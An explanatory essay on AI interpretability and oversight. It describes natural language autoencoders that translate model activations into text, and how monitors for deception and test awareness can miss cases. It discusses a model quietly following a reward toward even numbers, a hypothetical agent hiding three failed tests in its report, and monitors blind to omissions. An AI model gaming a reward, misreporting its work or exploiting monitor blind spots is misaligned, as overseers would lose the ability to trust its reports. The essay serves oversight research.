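Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid new vocabulary by describing a model's representations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a representation *h* and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild *h*. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version *ĥ* accurate:

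*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, then train them jointly while penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on summaries alone, the reconstructor accounts for 30–40% of the variation in the representations, and joint training raises this to 60–80%.

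Unlike a linear probe, the method doesn't need a list of concepts to look for. *LatentQA* describes a related tool that answers open-ended questions about representations, but training it requires a dataset that pairs representations with descriptions.

The descriptions have helped explain strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model were treating Russian as the user's real language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

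Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into representations, and shifted the model's activity by the difference between them. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number. A similar edit to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

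Many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text the model was reading, but they can't check claims about what the model believes this way.

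Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that overseers may catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

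### How a translation can hide a boundary

Even a description with no false details can mislead a reader whose concepts differ from the model's. In *natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so training uses reconstruction instead. But the verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the same model, so they probably share its concepts.

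Suppose a model's concept of "misleading" covers only false statements. Working as an agent, it runs 43 tests and reports the 40 that passed, leaving out the three that failed. The verbaliser describes its internal state as "giving the user an accurate report, with no intent to mislead". The reconstructor interprets these words as the model would and rebuilds the representation perfectly. An overseer reads the same words and concludes that the agent has hidden nothing. The reconstruction score can't detect this misreading because it only tests whether the two copies of the model use words in the same way.

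Rewording the description might not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, which is good evidence that the descriptions don't contain a secret code. But changing "no intent to mislead" to "no intent to deceive" would still hide the missing failures.

The overseers' own categories can cause a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect when a model represents that someone is testing it. They found it hard to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a test-like format. Their automatic grader counted a description that mentioned GPQA, a science benchmark, as awareness of a test ("Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question"), but not one that mentioned an exam ("Indian chemistry exam format"). Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions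 by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader applies the researchers' distinction, but the model may not distinguish exams from benchmarks in the same way.

The grader flagged few conversations from ordinary use. The researchers examined descriptions at 50 points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description suggested awareness of being tested. They flagged two of 50 coding conversations, both about designing tests. Those two are also borderline, since a model can represent the idea of a test without representing itself as being tested.

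### Writing and testing a goal at its boundary

People who write goals can make these problems easier to find by deciding some borderline cases in advance. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training an AI assistant that would turn an overseer's question into a testable criterion and then produce data that meets it, in a way the overseer has good reason to trust. Goal writers can apply the same approach by hand. For the rule "don't deceive the user", they could write pairs of cases that differ in one important respect:

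| Breaks the rule | Follows the rule |
|---|---|
| Reporting 40 passed tests and hiding three failures | Leaving out three failures because the user asked for passes only |
| Calling a 4.6% loss "broadly flat" | Calling a 4.6% loss "about 5%" |
| Presenting a flat-earther's speech as the model's own view | Giving the same speech in a role-play the user requested |

The first pair rules out two wrong concepts. A model that treats only false statements as deception will misclassify the left-hand case, and one that treats every omission as deception will misclassify the right-hand case. Even a hundred examples of obvious lies would rule out neither concept. The pairs should vary in topic and wording, or a model could learn to recognise the format instead of the distinction.

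The people who wrote the rule will disagree about some cases. For example, an agent organising a surprise party for its user's sister may have to mislead the sister, but the rule mentions only the user. The writers can settle such a case themselves or tell the model to ask. They should also keep some pairs out of training, because a model that has seen the answers could repeat them without applying the same boundary to other cases.

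The same pairs can test a monitor, whose false alarms are easier to count than its misses. Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs, 100 of which involve deception, and a monitor flags 140 runs, 40 of them correctly. Reviewers who read every flagged run will find the 100 false alarms. They won't learn that the monitor missed 60 deceptive runs, because those are among the 9,860 that nobody read.

Overseers can read a random sample of unflagged runs to look for deception the monitor missed, but the sample has to be large. With 60 missed cases among 9,860 unflagged runs, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 16% of the time. Overseers can also plant cases they know to be deceptive and count how many the monitor catches. This takes less work, but the result applies only to deception that resembles the planted cases.

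A monitor's overall recall can still hide a kind of case that its concept leaves out. If 90 planted cases are false statements and 10 are omissions, a monitor that catches every false statement and no omissions has a recall of 90%. Reporting recall separately for each kind shows that it misses every omission. This is especially important for monitors built on sparse autoencoder latents, because absorption can make an otherwise good detector miss a common kind of case, and changing the dictionary size can change which cases it misses.
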